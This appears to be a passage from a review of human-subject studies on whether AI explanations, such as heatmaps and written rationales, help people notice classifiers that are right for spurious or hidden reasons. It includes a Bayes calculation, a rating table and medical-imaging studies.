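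In the experiment, people trusted an unreliable system more when it gave explanations. No group received truthful explanations, so the experiment does not show whether misleading ones raise trust more than truthful ones. The experiments in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) test heatmaps with a stricter, three-group design. One group sees explanations, another sees none, and a third sees an uninformative map that marks whatever stands out in the picture. A group like the third would show whether an effect comes from an explanation's content or merely from its presence.

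### Why a correct label lowers suspicion

A wrong label gives the reader a reason to look for a fault, and a right one does not. Suppose one classifier in five relies on a spurious cue. Those classifiers are right 80% of the time, and the others are right 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a reader who sees one label should revise the 20% chance of a fault as follows:

after a right label: (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 17%

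after a wrong label: (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 50%

A classifier that relies on a spurious cue may make few mistakes until the cue disappears. Readers who examine the explanations of wrong labels first, which is sensible when time is short, will therefore overlook most of the predictions that rely on the cue. If cue-reliant classifiers were right 95% of the time, like the others, seeing a right or wrong label would not change the 20% probability that a classifier relies on the cue.

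Some evidence suggests that people do behave this way. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that people's attention to explanations depended on how surprising the explanations were. Its participants recorded their own choice before they saw the AI's. For one kind of task, the researchers conclude that they could properly test the effect of an explanation's content only when the AI disagreed with that first choice. In the experiment by Sadeghi and colleagues, SAL3's answers were guesses, so its agreement with a participant's first answer was no evidence that the answer was right. Yet agreement multiplied the odds of higher confidence by about 10, a much larger effect than the explanations had.

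Müller's first study found a more complicated pattern. The table shows the ratings for pictures that the AI had classified as dangerous, grouped by whether the participant agreed with the AI.

| Type of concept | Participant agreed | Participant disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | 90.8 | 40.7 |
| Generalisation | 78.5 | 38.5 |
| Wrong action | 81.3 | 37.4 |
| Wrong relation | 65.9 | 21.7 |
| Irrelevant | 44.3 | 18.3 |

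People rated an AI slightly higher when it reached the expected answer from irrelevant clothing than when it reached an unexpected answer from a precise concept. But when they agreed with the AI's answer, they still rated it 46.5 points higher for using a precise concept than an irrelevant one. The gap was 22.4 points when they disagreed, perhaps because they already gave wrong decisions low ratings.

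Müller told participants that their ratings could take the decision into account, so the higher scores for expected answers are not necessarily a mistake. She also made participants look at the snippets and explain their ratings in writing, so a correct label may do more harm in ordinary use, where people can ignore the explanation altogether. None of these experiments paired the same false explanation with right and wrong labels and counted how often people noticed it was false, which would be the most direct test.

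### Doctors and other experts

Most participants so far were students or people recruited online, who worked briefly on unfamiliar tasks. The architecture experiment took 15 minutes on average and the one with curves about 12. Someone who uses a system for months might learn to spot its false reasons. But some of the artificial tasks were probably easier than real ones. Müller and Klausing repeated exactly the same background, whereas a real model might respond to sunny weather or rural scenery, which would be harder to notice across different pictures.

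In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The advice came with no explanation for 20 cases, a heatmap for 20, a written explanation for 20 and both for 20. Three radiologists had rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained.

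When the advice was correct but the explanation contained many errors, the explanation made the participating doctors and students less accurate. When the advice was wrong, an explanation full of correct information misled them into agreeing with it. They apparently judged the advice by the quality of its explanation, which works when good explanations accompany correct advice and bad ones accompany wrong advice, but fails when the advice is right for the wrong reasons.

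The ratings measured whether explanations were medically correct, not whether they were faithful. If a model relied on a hospital marker but wrote a correct description of pneumonia, the explanation would receive a high rating and probably convince readers. The study therefore shows how people respond to false medical statements, but not whether they can tell when an explanation hides a false reason for the prediction.

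Other studies of experts give little reassurance. *User Trust on an Explainable AI-based Medical Diagnosis Support System* (2022) reports that medical experts trusted explanations of wrong predictions more than those of correct ones for three findings: an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and fluid around the lungs. Only a few experts took part. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% with heatmaps added, but the last increase was not significant. The heatmaps were not deliberately false, so the test shows only that they added little to the predictions. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

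Expertise seems to offer some protection. Baer and colleagues cite a bird-identification experiment by Morrison and colleagues (2024), in which wrong explanations lowered accuracy particularly among non-experts. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), a study of 136 people by some of the same researchers, also found that imperfect explanations affected people's reliance on advice and their accuracy in identifying birds.

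### Designs that helped people notice

People can recognise a false reason when the explanation isolates it. Sadeghi and colleagues describe an earlier study in which explanations revealed that a model labelled wolves correctly only because of the snow behind them. Participants then trusted the model less. Müller and Klausing cite several other experiments in which concept-based explanations helped people detect that a model relied on backgrounds or watermarks. They point out that those explanations typically showed one feature by itself, so people did not have to notice a repeated background while also judging distance, direction and action.

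Knowing which cues to look for also helps people reject faulty models. In the dog-breed experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, only participants who had heard about the possible cues and saw explanations that named them did so.

Kayser and colleagues found that written explanations alone made doctors and students rely too much on the AI, and that adding a heatmap lessened this effect. The combination was the most useful of the three kinds of explanation. This may be because the heatmap let readers check whether the AI's evidence lay where the text placed it. That would fit the finding by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), cited by Spitzer and colleagues, that explanations can reduce overreliance if they make advice easier to verify.

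*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* proposes a system in which users explain their own decision and use the AI to analyse how individual features might affect it. Users would have to think about the reasons even when they already agreed with the AI's label. The proposal still needs a test in which the AI gives correct labels with planted false reasons, because an improvement in overall accuracy would not show that users had noticed the false reasons.
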